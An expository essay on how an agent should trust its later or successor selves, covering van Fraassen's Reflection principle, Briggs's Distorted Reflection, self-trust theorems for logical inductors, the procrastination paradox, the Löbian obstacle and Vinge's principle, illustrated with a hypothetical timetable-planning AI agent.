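In general, Reflection requires an agent's current credence to equal the average of its possible later credences, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Under this expectation form of the principle, the agent can be certain that its credence will change, as it is here, but it cannot expect the credence to rise or fall on average.

### The betting argument

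Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book whose bets take place at different times. Suppose the agent expects to become overconfident. It thinks there is an even chance that its later credence in A will be 0.9, but if so, it now gives A only 0.5. A bookmaker who knows this can proceed as follows:

1. At step 10 he pays the agent 50 pence for a ticket that pays one pound if A is true. They agree to cancel the sale if the agent's later credence is not 0.9.
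2. At the same time they bet 20 pence at even odds on the later credence. The agent wins if it is 0.9, and the bookmaker wins if it is anything else.
3. If the agent's credence at step 800,000 is 0.9, he sells it an identical ticket for 90 pence.

If the later credence is 0.9, the payouts on the two tickets cancel out. The agent has lost 40 pence on the tickets and won 20 pence on the side bet. If the later credence is anything else, the agent loses only the side bet. Either way it is 20 pence worse off, although it considered each bet fair at the time. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) sets out the same argument for any pair of mismatched numbers.

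David Christensen objected in 1991 that such a loss doesn't prove that anyone is irrational. If one colleague gives A a credence of 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, a bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays £1 if A is true from the first for 50 pence and sell it to the second for 90. He is guaranteed a profit, but the colleagues aren't irrational just because they disagree. Christensen thought an agent may disagree with its later self in the same way.

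Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, responded to such doubts by arguing that coherence over time is a property of a strategy, not of two separate sets of credences. Suppose an agent's credence in A, given that a probe succeeds, is 0.5, but it plans to raise its credence in A to 0.9 if the probe succeeds. The plan already conflicts with its present beliefs. To avoid this, the agent should plan to conditionalize, that is, to set its credence in A after learning E to its earlier credence in A given E.

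This is a good defence of conditionalization, but it doesn't rescue the argument for Reflection, because the overconfident agent fears that it will value the ticket at 90 pence rather than planning to. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, therefore distinguishes Dutch books that expose incoherence from those that expose only self-doubt, and argues that the Dutch book for Reflection exposes only self-doubt. An agent with good reason to doubt its later judgment would gain nothing by pretending to trust it.

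Van Fraassen later stopped relying on bets. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), he imagined a weather forecaster who goes on air at six in the evening, announces a 50% chance of rain, and updates the forecast overnight. Someone reads the forecaster's manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data arrive. The evening forecast is then defective, whether or not anyone bets on it.

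This defect makes the agent poorly calibrated. Suppose that for each of 100 schools the timetable agent starts with a credence of 0.8 that its search will succeed, and its code guarantees that this credence will be 0.4 by step 800,000. The search can't succeed for both 80% and 40% of the schools. If it succeeds for 60%, both forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points.

Van Fraassen drew a more general principle from this case, which requires only that an agent's present opinion lie within the range of opinions it might later have. If its later credence could be either 0.9 or 0.3, its present credence can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. The principle also applies to people whose opinions are too vague to express as exact numbers, but it still assumes that the later opinions deserve respect.

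### Later selves that know less

Christensen's best-known example is a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain you will take it, you know you will later be 99% confident that you can fly. Reflection then requires you to be 99% confident now, which is absurd. The range principle requires the same, since 99% is the only credence you expect to have.

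William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves ordinary forgetting rather than a drug. You are eating spaghetti and can see it on your plate. In a year you will have forgotten this meal, but you will remember that you have spaghetti about one evening in ten, so your credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1. You shouldn't adopt that credence now. Similarly, if the timetable agent deletes its notes on dead ends to save memory, its later credence may rest on less evidence than it has now.

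An agent's later credence can get worse without any loss of memory. In a case that Briggs takes from Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the trip with false ones of the mountains. You are now in the mountains and certain of it. You will keep your true memories, but once you arrive you will know that you would have the same memories if you had gone by sea. Your credence that you came through the mountains will then fall to 0.5, but you shouldn't lower it to 0.5 now.

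A later self may also respond to evidence too strongly. In an example from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed, and he is eloquent enough to make you certain that he knows. If we add the assumption that he tells the truth when he knows and guesses when he doesn't, your present credence in heads, given that he will convince you of heads, should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, whereas Reflection would require 1.

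An AI agent may face a similar problem near a deadline. In Barkan and colleagues' software-repair experiments, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Suppose the timetable agent's record shows that when its credence at step 800,000 was 0.9, the search succeeded only half the time. Then at step 10, if it assumes that its later credence will be 0.9, it should give A a credence of 0.5, not 0.9.

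One apparent counterexample, from Luc Bovens, is unconvincing. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for an important hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs thinks she shouldn't lower her credence yet, because expecting contrary evidence is different from having it. But if she expects that such evidence will probably appear and justify her doubts, the fate of similar discoveries is already evidence about hers. She has the same reason to be cautious as a student who knows that most theses are late.

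Deferring to a later forecast can help or hurt, as the forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected from GPT-5.2 Codex illustrate. On average, these fell towards the true success rate during the work, so a forecaster that expected the fall could have started lower and been more accurate. But they rose again after the work was finished, so deferring to the final forecast would have made the first one slightly less accurate.

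### Correcting for expected distortion

To repair Reflection, Briggs first restricts it to an agent that is certain it will learn only true things and will conditionalize on them. Such an agent can arrive at a credence of 0.9 in A only through evidence that, by its present credences, makes A 90% likely. Averaging over all such evidence still gives 0.9, so Reflection holds. Briggs calls this version Qualified Reflection and derives it from the rules of probability and a few assumptions, including that the agent knows its own present credences.

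Few agents can be certain that they will always reason well. Briggs therefore adds a second principle, Distorted Reflection, which takes expected errors into account. Call the distortion the difference between the agent's later credence and the credence that its present standards would support in that situation. The correction then amounts to

P₀(A given P₁(A) = r) = r − (expected distortion, given P₁(A) = r).

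Suppose that when the timetable agent reaches a credence of 0.9 in A, there is a 3/4 chance that the evidence supports that credence and a 1/4 chance that the agent has overlooked a difficulty and the evidence supports only 0.5. The expected distortion is 1/4 × 0.4, or 0.1, so the agent should now give A a credence of 0.8, assuming that its later credence will be 0.9. If the chance of such a mistake were only 1 in 100, the correction would be 0.004. An agent that is nearly certain to reason well should nearly obey Reflection.

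The correction also covers the drug, whose distortion is almost 0.99. But the agent has to estimate the size of the distortion from its record or some other source. If it has a record of its own overconfidence, it can often do better than correcting its forecast at step 10, by storing the correction so that its credence at step 800,000 will be 0.5 instead of 0.9. In 1994, Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described an idealised reasoner of this sort, named Rational Joe. He makes mistakes, but he corrects any he notices and doesn't expect his remaining errors to lean in one direction, so his expected later credence is still the right one to have now.

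An agent that forgets something may need to defer to its earlier beliefs. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) proposes that an agent should defer to whichever of its two states of belief it judges better placed. Its earlier self should defer to its later one if it will learn something in between, but if it will forget something or become confused, its later self should defer to its earlier one, so far as it can find out what it used to believe. Spohn thinks this rule explains why people put effort into archives and museums. The timetable agent could follow the rule by saving its credence before it deletes its notes.

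Spohn also argues that every change of belief is either favourable or unfavourable, but this is doubtful when an agent learns and forgets at the same time. By step 800,000 the timetable agent may have studied the hardest lessons but deleted its record of earlier schools. Neither its earlier credence nor its later one then uses all the evidence, so the agent would do better to combine them than to adopt either.

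### Trust without equality

A later credence can be useful even if it isn't exactly right. Kevin Dorst and four other philosophers proposed weaker conditions for trust in 2021. The simplest replaces the equation in Reflection with an inequality:

P₀(A given P₁(A) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every claim A and every threshold t.

If you learn that your later self will be at least 80% confident in A, you should be at least 80% confident in A too. Let A be the claim that the search will succeed, and suppose the timetable agent's later credences are too cautious. When its credence in A is 0.9, the search succeeds 95% of the time, and when its credence is 0.3, the search succeeds 20% of the time. Reflection fails at both values. But the "at least" rule holds for both A and "not A", because the search succeeds more than 90% of the time when the agent is 90% confident of success, and fails more than 70% of the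 time when it is 70% confident of failure.

Dorst and his co-authors prefer a condition that extends the inequality from claims to quantities, such as the value of a plan. If the present self learns that the later self will expect a quantity to be at least t, the present self should also expect it to be at least t. They proved that this condition holds exactly when the present self would rather leave any decision to the later self than choose an option now. The condition is equivalent to Reflection if the later self is certain of its own credences, and is weaker only if the later self may be unsure of them.

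Suppose again that the timetable agent expects its later credence to be 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance. The clash-free timetable is worth 10 units and the crude one 6, so the agent's later self will carry on with the clash-free timetable at 0.9 and switch to the crude one at 0.3. In the second row of the table, however, the true chance is only 0.5 when the later credence is 0.9.

| Later self | Commit now to the search | Commit now to the crude timetable | Leave the choice to the later self |
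| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Overconfident | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |

An agent that expects to be accurate later should wait, but one that expects to be overconfident and can't correct the error should commit to the crude timetable now. Ulysses did something similar when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, because he knew the Sirens' song would distort his judgment.

### When the later self learns by thinking

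If an agent changes its mind only by conditionalizing on what it observes, ordinary probability theory guarantees the expectation form of Reflection. Suppose a message from the school will reveal whether E is true. The agent's present credence in A is already

P(A) = P(A given E) × P(E) + P(A given not E) × P(not E),

which is the average of the credences it might have after reading the message.

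The timetable agent receives no messages. Its credence at step 800,000 and the truth or falsity of A both follow from code and data it already has, so a logically omniscient reasoner would already know both. The agent is uncertain about them because its reasoning is limited. Its credences may also break the rules of probability, so those rules don't guarantee that its present credence equals its expected later credence. Spohn excludes mathematical claims from his principles because he thinks they need different methods.

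The expectation form is still easy to justify if the later self is certain to have finished the calculation. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.1 to "the millionth digit of pi is a 7" and will have computed the digit by tomorrow. Tomorrow's credence will be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. The agent should therefore expect tomorrow's credence to be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which is its credence now. The expectation form is harder to justify if the later self has thought more but still doesn't know the answer.

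Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of the expectation form that covers this case for logical inductors, whose credences behave like market prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. Let φₙ be the claim that the search will succeed for school n, and let m be a later day that depends on n, such as day 2n. Write Pₙ for the inductor's credences on day n and Eₙ for the averages that it calculates from them. The theorem of no expected net update states that

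Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)"),

where ≈ₙ means that the difference between the two sides tends to zero as n grows. In words, the inductor learns to give each claim the credence that it expects to give it later. If it knows what its later credences in a series of such claims will be, it learns to adopt them in advance.

Garrabrant and colleagues define Eₙ as an average of credences about thresholds. On day 10, for example, the inductor averages its credences that the later credence is above 0, above 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. If it assigns probability 0.5 each to later credences of 0.3 and 0.9, its credence is 1 for the three lowest thresholds, 0.5 for the next six and 0 for the last, which average to 0.6. On later days it uses more thresholds, so the average becomes more precise.

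A trader could exploit a persistent gap between today's price and the price expected later. Suppose a ticket on φₙ costs 50 cents today, but the inductor's expected price for day m is 60 cents. The trader buys the ticket for 50 cents and sells, for 60 cents, a contract to pay whatever the ticket's price is on day m. On that day, the trader sells the ticket and pays the same amount on the contract, so the trader keeps the 10-cent difference whether the price is 30 cents or 90. If 10-cent gaps kept appearing, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

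The trade resembles van Fraassen's Dutch book, but here it supports a theorem about logical inductors, which follow one fixed procedure and aren't affected by drugs or lost notes. The theorem doesn't apply to a person or a language model whose judgment gets worse under pressure. Like the introspection theorem, it guarantees nothing about any one school.

### Self-trust and blurred knowledge

No expected net update concerns the average of all possible later credences. An agent may also want to know what to believe if its later credence is high. The self-trust theorem deals with this and resembles the inequality of Dorst and his co-authors. Very roughly, it states that

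Pₙ(φₙ given Pₘ(φₙ) > p) is at least about p.

Even if the inductor assigns φₙ a low probability today, it assigns φₙ a probability of at least about 95% conditional on its later credence in φₙ being above 95%.

Taken literally, the rough version is false for some claims about the later credence itself. One example is the sentence "On day m, my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5." If the later credence is above 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor should give it a credence of 0 on that assumption, but the rough version requires at least 0.5. The inductor's day-m credence in this sentence will be extremely close to 0.5, just as its present credences in such sentences settle at the threshold.

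The exact theorem avoids the problem by replacing the sharp question "Is the later credence above p?" with a gradual scale. For a small positive number δ, define

Ind(x > p) = 0 if x is at most p, (x − p)/δ if x is between p and p + δ, and 1 if x is at least p + δ.

Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The self-trust theorem then states that

Eₙ("1(φₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)") ≳ₙ p × Eₙ("Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)"),

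where ≳ₙ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that tends to zero. (Both p and δ may change with n.) In words, if we give more weight to cases in which the later credence is clearly above p, the claim is true in at least about a fraction p of the weighted cases.

Suppose the later credence in the self-referential sentence is equally likely to be 0.4999 or 0.5001, and let p be 0.5. The sentence is true at 0.4999 and false at 0.5001. With a sharp test, the left side of the inequality is 0 because the sentence is never true when the later credence is above 0.5. The right side is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the inequality fails badly.

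With a gradual scale and δ = 0.01, a later credence of 0.5001 gets a weight of 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. The left side is still 0, but the right side shrinks to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025. The right side tends to 0 as the later credence approaches 0.5, so the inequality holds in the limit.

If we instead set p to 0.48, both 0.4999 and 0.5001 get full weight. The sentence is true in half of these cases, more than the required 48%. So an inductor that knows only that its later credence will be very close to 0.5 can trust that credence and assign the sentence a probability of about 0.5. If it knew that the later credence would be exactly 0.5, it would know that the sentence was false.

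The same problem can arise for ordinary claims when the agent's confidence affects its work. The agent in the earlier example takes on a second school if its credence that it will finish the first is at least 0.5, which reduces its chance of finishing the first from 0.9 to 0.2. If it learns that its later credence will be exactly 0.5, its credence now should be 0.2, because it will take on the second school. If it instead knows only that its later credence will be very close to 0.5, and that such credences are slightly below 0.5 in three cases out of seven, its chance of finishing the first is 0.5. It can then adopt the later credence, as with the weighted coin toss.

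### Why the agent still has to think

The timetable agent may adopt its forecast of its later credence as its credence now if it expects to keep its evidence and reason at least as well as it does now, and if the later credence won't make the claim false. If it expects the later credence to be too high or too low by a known amount, it can correct the forecast first. Using the forecast is most helpful when the agent can learn about its later credence with little effort. For example, a copy of the agent on a faster machine might already have reached step 800,000 and reported its credence in A, or the agent might know from its record that its credences usually fall by 20 points along the way.

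The principle saves the agent work only if it has an independent way to find the average of its later credence in A. Otherwise, it has to estimate that average by judging how promising the search looks, which is the same judgment it needs for A itself.

Even a correct average of 0.9 and 0.3 doesn't tell the agent which credence is right for this school, which is what it most needs to know. The accurate agent in the table gains 1.5 units over either immediate choice by waiting to find out.

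## What if every step leaves the task to a later self?

Waiting for a better-informed later self helps only if some later self acts. An agent that always has a reason to leave a task to its successor (a later version of itself or an agent it builds) may never do the task. In the procrastination paradox, no agent ever does the task, even though each appears to have a proof that waiting is safe.

Imagine a button and an endless line of agents, one for each time step. They all want somebody to press the button, no matter when. Each agent searches for a proof that a later agent will press it. If it finds one, it waits. Otherwise, it presses the button itself.

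Agent 1 reasons about agent 2 as follows:

1. Agent 2 will either press the button or find a proof that an agent after it will.
2. If agent 2 presses the button, then an agent after agent 1 presses it.
3. If agent 2 finds a proof that an agent after it will press the button, then some agent after it will.
4. In either case, an agent after agent 1 presses the button.

Agent 1 takes this as a proof and waits. Agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 3, and each later agent does the same about its successor, so no agent ever presses the button.

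### The step that fails

Step 3 is the mistake. Agent 2 does find a proof that a later agent will press the button, but the conclusion is false. Agent 1 accepts step 3 because it trusts agent 2's reasoning, which depends on the same trust in agent 3. Because the sequence of agents never ends, this trust is never based on anything except trust in the next agent.

The problem is in step 3, which has no support because the chain of reasoning has no starting point. Step 4 follows from the first three steps by ordinary logic.

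Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a version with a single agent that can press the button or do nothing at each step. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. They compare it to a person who is always planning to do some work later. They argue that the reasoning applies however the agent works, as long as it has enough trust in its successor's reasoning.

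### No endless line can trust soundly

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. It is sound if everything it proves about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is true. Suppose each agent in an infinite series uses its own theory, which includes ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next agent's theory is sound. Then none of the theories is sound. The AI researcher Yudkowsky presents this theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a 2013 workshop, and credits it to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong.

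The button example gives a proof, provided a program can list the theories. Each Tₙ proves steps 1 to 4 for its own agent, because step 3 only states that the next theory is sound. Every agent therefore finds a proof that a later agent will press the button, and waits. No agent ever presses it, so every theory in the series has proved something false.

These theories may still be consistent. T₁ proves that somebody presses the button at some step, and for any particular step, it can also prove that the agent waits. No finite number of these proofs contradicts the claim that somebody presses the button at some other step. In his note, Yudkowsky states the theorem in terms of nonstandard models, which are mathematical structures that satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers" greater than all the ordinary ones. In such a structure, somebody presses the button at a step that comes after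 every step an actual agent could reach.

### An agent that can't approve its own copy

An agent could avoid the paradox by using a theory that doesn't prove its own soundness or its successor's, but the agent would then have trouble approving harmless changes to its own code.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent that has a safe default act, such as doing nothing. A part of the agent that its programmers don't fully trust may suggest a different act, with a proof that its expected result is at least as good as the default's. The agent takes the suggested act if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. The programmers can see that this agent will do at least as well as the default, as long as everything its theory proves is true.

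Suppose the suggested act is to install a new version of the agent with the same design. To approve it, the agent has to repeat the programmers' argument. The new version will either take its default act or have a proof that another act is at least as good. But the agent can rely on that proof only if it assumes that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same theory, the agent has to prove its own theory sound. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved this would also prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent agent therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

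The obstacle is useful in the button case, because an agent that presses by default will press if it can't prove that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring back the paradox. An agent must trust its successors enough to improve itself, but if it trusts them too much, it may leave a task undone forever.

They find the same obstacle in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better. The machine has trouble proving that any act is strictly better than carrying on as it is, because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if the machine carried on, it might come across a faulty proof that happened to lead it to the best possible plan.

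The simplest way round the obstacle is to use a sequence of theories. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent has only T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. In the button problem, the first seven agents would wait and the eighth would press. But each successor can prove less than the agent that built it, and Fallenstein and Soares don't find this solution satisfactory.

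The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, concedes that real agents are unlikely ever to choose every act by proof. It still defends formal proofs as the best available model of how an agent could reason abstractly about a successor. Even an agent that normally uses probabilities might want a proof before it replaced its own code.

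### When there is a last agent

Now suppose the line has only 101 agents, and the code of the last one makes it press the button if nobody else has. Agent 100 can read this code and prove that waiting is safe. Agent 1 can too, because the button will get pressed whatever the agents in between do. None of the first 100 agents needs step 3. They all wait, and the last agent presses the button.

This works because the last agent's code is simple. If the last agent began by searching for a proof that an agent after it would press the button, the others would have to prove that it wouldn't find one. Unless the search was short enough to simulate, they would need to prove that the last agent's theory was consistent, and the Löbian obstacle would return.

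This backward reasoning from a deadline also works for longer tasks, but the last safe moment comes earlier. If the timetable agent knows that its search needs at most 600,000 steps, it can start as late as step 400,000 and still be certain of finishing by step one million. If it doesn't know a useful upper bound on the search's length, it has no last safe moment, and every delay may lower its chance of finishing.

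A deadline also makes the ladder of theories more useful. An agent with a budget of a million steps can't rewrite itself more than a million times, so if it starts with the millionth theory above T₀, it won't run out of theories.

Agents may put off work even when they have a deadline. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, examine groups of agents that must perform a costly act a certain number of times within a fixed number of steps. Each agent wants the group to finish but wants to do as little of the work as possible. They found that an agent that can't see how the others work tends to delay its share, a pattern they call critical completion. For example, if a task needs 20 acts in 100 steps and only one agent is willing to do them, one per step, it can wait until step 81 to start. From then on, a single missed step makes the task fail.

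### The cost of handing over

Each hand-over may carry a small risk of losing the task, for example because a successor misreads its notes. If that risk is 1%, the chance that the task survives n hand-overs is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 hand-overs, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. If the first 100 agents in the line of 101 all wait, there is only about a 37% chance that anybody presses the button.

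An agent that cares only about the button should then press it at once, since waiting gives at most a 99% chance. It needs some other reason to wait, such as a cost. Suppose each agent values a press at 10 units, whoever makes it, and pays 0.15 units if it presses the button itself. Pressing is then worth 9.85. We can work out what each agent should do by starting with the last:

| Agent | If it waits | Value of waiting | Best act |
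| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | Nobody presses | 0 | Press |
| 100 | Agent 101 presses after one hand-over | 9.90 | Wait |
| 99 | Agent 101 presses after two hand-overs | 9.80 | Press |
| 98 | Agent 99 presses after one hand-over | 9.90 | Wait |

The pattern continues back to agent 1, which presses immediately. With correct forecasts, the task never goes through more than one hand-over.

But if each agent wrongly expects the next one to press, waiting always seems to be worth 9.90 units, so the first 100 agents all wait. For agent 1, waiting is actually worth only about 3.7 units. The naive professor made the same mistake when he expected to write his review the following week.

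People also make the mistake of leaving a task to a later self who never does it. *Rational procrastination* describes a man who has often decided that his future self will make a phone call, but has never made it. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) studies people who are partly aware of their lack of self-control. They may pass up a worthwhile task because they plan to do a better one, which they never complete.

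The backward calculation has no place to start if the line of agents is endless. The same costs and risks could lead the odd-numbered agents to press the button and the even-numbered ones to wait, or the reverse. But it is still a mistake for all of them to wait, because an agent that correctly expected nobody else to press would press it itself.

### Is infinite time to blame?

One objection is that the paradox is only a curiosity about infinity, since no real agent has endless successors. Other problems with infinite time also have no good answer. For instance, if pressing a button at step t gives a reward of t units, there is no best time to press it, because waiting one more step always gives a larger reward. An agent that can't solve that problem hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

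The agents in the paradox do have a good option, pressing the button, but they reject it because they trust a false proof. Limits on an agent's memory and speed don't necessarily prevent this kind of reasoning, since Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with such limits. The line of 101 agents would avoid the paradox even if each agent could search for proofs indefinitely, because the line has a last member.

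The importance of unsound trust depends on what the agent is trying to prove. Suppose its theory includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent but may be unsound.

| Type of claim | Example | Can the theory prove it when it is false? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By a fixed step | Somebody presses the button by step one million | No |
| Never | Nobody ever deletes the staff records | No |
| At some time | Somebody presses the button at some step | Yes |

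If the claim about step one million is false, a finite calculation shows that it is, and arithmetic can turn that calculation into a proof. A consistent theory therefore can't also prove that the claim is true. The same applies if somebody deletes the records at, say, step 5,000. But no finite calculation refutes the claim that somebody will press the button at some time, since it could still happen later. (All this assumes that the theory describes the agents' code correctly.)

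The objection is therefore right about completion claims, which always have a deadline. A timetable agent with a consistent theory can't falsely prove that it will finish by step one million, however much it trusts its successors. But the paradox is a problem for an agent whose goal has no date. Seeing 1,000 others wait doesn't strictly refute such an agent's belief that somebody will press the button one day. A programmer can reduce the danger by giving every task a deadline.

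### Repairs for tasks without a deadline

Endless trust is possible for goals about what must never happen. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* constructs a series in which every theory is sound, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Theory Tₙ consists of arithmetic plus one axiom: "If n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent." For any particular n, arithmetic can check the code number by calculation, so Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent. Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for a goal such as "do not destroy the world", because a consistent theory can't prove a false "never" claim. An agent can therefore approve an unlimited series of successors that will respect the goal. The method doesn't help with the button, because the agents there want something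 to happen and set no date for it.

Discounting, which gives later results less weight, lets this method handle the button problem. Suppose a press loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. Pressing now is worth 1 and pressing later is worth at most 0.99, so every agent should press at once. Discounting also allows a finite calculation to refute a false claim that one long-term plan is at least as good as another. If plan A is worth less than plan B, then at some finite step B has already earned more than A could earn in total, even if A received the highest possible reward from then on. Fallenstein and Soares use this to show that an agent can trust its successors' proofs about discounted rewards without end.

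But discounting changes what the agent wants. The original agents didn't care how soon somebody pressed the button, whereas an agent that discounts by 1% a step values a press 100 steps away 37% as much as a press now. If the timetable agent discounted at that rate, it would give almost no weight to anything more than 1,000 steps ahead. A much lower rate would suit it better, but the right rate depends on how much delay matters.

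Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, don't solve the problem. Let Bₙ be a program that outputs 1 if agent n presses the button and otherwise copies the oracle's reported output for Bₙ₊₁. Suppose each agent waits if the oracle reports that the next program is certain to output 1. If they all wait, every program copies the next one, so the oracle can report 1 for all of them without contradiction. Those reports imply that some agent will press the button, but none does. If there is a last agent, its program has nothing to copy and outputs 1 only if that agent presses, so the oracle can't report 1 when nobody presses.

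An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can still put off a task forever if it is certain that its successor's credences are right. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a system that Paul Christiano devised so that an AI could trust successors that use the same mathematics. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. A credence below 1 that the task will get done does help if the agent acts on it. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that nobody will ever press the button, and pressing it has no downside, it should press it now.

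### Trusting a successor's decisions

More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an agent would leave its successor's decisions alone. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. The paper builds on Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that is willing to pay has an expected gain of 45 dollars. After heads, though, most agents would see no reason to pay, so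 their earlier selves would want to change their code. An updateless agent pays even then, so its earlier self has no reason to change its code.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a response to every possible situation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its results depend only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. They admit this isn't very satisfying. All the decisions come from one calculation, so the agent isn't really trusting a later self.

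In a more realistic version, the agent makes each decision separately, so it has to predict its other decisions. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a green and a red button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets 10 dollars if it picks green both times, 5 if it picks red both times, and nothing otherwise. If its credence that it picks green the other time is p, green is worth 10p and red is worth 5(1 − p), so it should pick green only if p is above 1/3. An agent that expects to pick red can therefore end up with 5 dollars when it could have had 10.

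Demski and colleagues prove that this second type of agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but only under stronger assumptions. Each modification may change only one later response, and the agent must not expect coordination problems like the one with the two buttons. It must also expect its later choice to be at least as good as the best option it can identify now. They compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

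That last assumption allows the agent to overestimate its later self, as the agents in the endless line do. If each agent is certain that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it has no reason to modify the successor, and nobody presses the button. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent won't modify its successor, but it doesn't guarantee that the successor will do the task.

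Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They would like to extend them to agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations, starting with logical inductors. But an updateless agent acts on what it would have committed to at the start, when a logical inductor's credences can be almost anything.

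## How far can an agent predict one smarter than itself?

An agent may leave a task to a successor because it expects the successor to do it better. But if the successor is better, the agent may be unable to foresee what the successor will do. The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a character with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him recalling that the editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it.

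Vinge's principle is the claim that, in a rich enough domain, an agent cannot predict the exact actions of a more intelligent one. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI safety wiki Arbital, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### The argument from chess

Suppose you are a weaker player than Deep Blue but claim that you can predict its moves. The argument against you has four steps:

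1. If you are right, you can name Deep Blue's move in every position before your own time runs out.
2. Anyone who can name a chess move can make it.
3. You could therefore play exactly as Deep Blue does, and you would be at least as strong.
4. But you are weaker, so there must be positions in which you can't name its move in time.

The last step works only in a game where another player can be stronger than you. In noughts and crosses, most adults can learn a best move for every position, so no computer can outplay them. *What is Vinge's principle?* therefore calls a domain rich relative to a given level of intelligence if agents at that level cannot make perfect decisions in it. Noughts and crosses is rich for a small child but not for an adult. An adult may still fail to predict a perfect player's exact move, because several moves can be equally good.

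The principle compares agents that have the same time and the same tools. A reader of the Arbital article correctly objects that you could predict Deep Blue's every move, without any skill at chess, by working through its calculations on paper. But if the program used a billion steps for a move and you did one step a second, you would need about 32 years. A copy of Deep Blue on a faster computer would give you the move in time, but then you and the computer together would play as well as Deep Blue.

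Step 2 holds in chess because moving a piece is easy. It doesn't hold for sprinting, because you can correctly predict that a champion will run straight to the finishing line in under ten seconds and still be unable to do it yourself. The principle applies to acts that are hard to choose but easy to perform, such as handing in a timetable. If the timetable agent could predict exactly which clash-free timetable its later self will hand in, it could hand that timetable in now.

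### How many moves could a weaker player predict?

The argument shows only that you can't predict every move. If Deep Blue's king is in check and it has one legal move, a beginner can predict that move with certainty. We can estimate how many correct predictions the argument allows by using the Elo rating formula, which converts a difference in chess ratings into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player with an advantage of D points has an expected score of

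1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

An advantage of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which leaves 0.09 for the weaker player.

Suppose the weaker player tries to copy the stronger one by always making the move she predicts the stronger one would make. If all her predictions were right, she would play as an equal and score 0.5 on average. She can score only 0.09, so wrong predictions must lower her average score by at least 0.41 points a game. A game is worth at most one point, so she must make at least one wrong prediction in at least 41% of games. In a game of 40 moves, an error rate of 1.3% per move is enough for that. The argument is therefore consistent with a player 400 points weaker predicting almost 99% of the moves.

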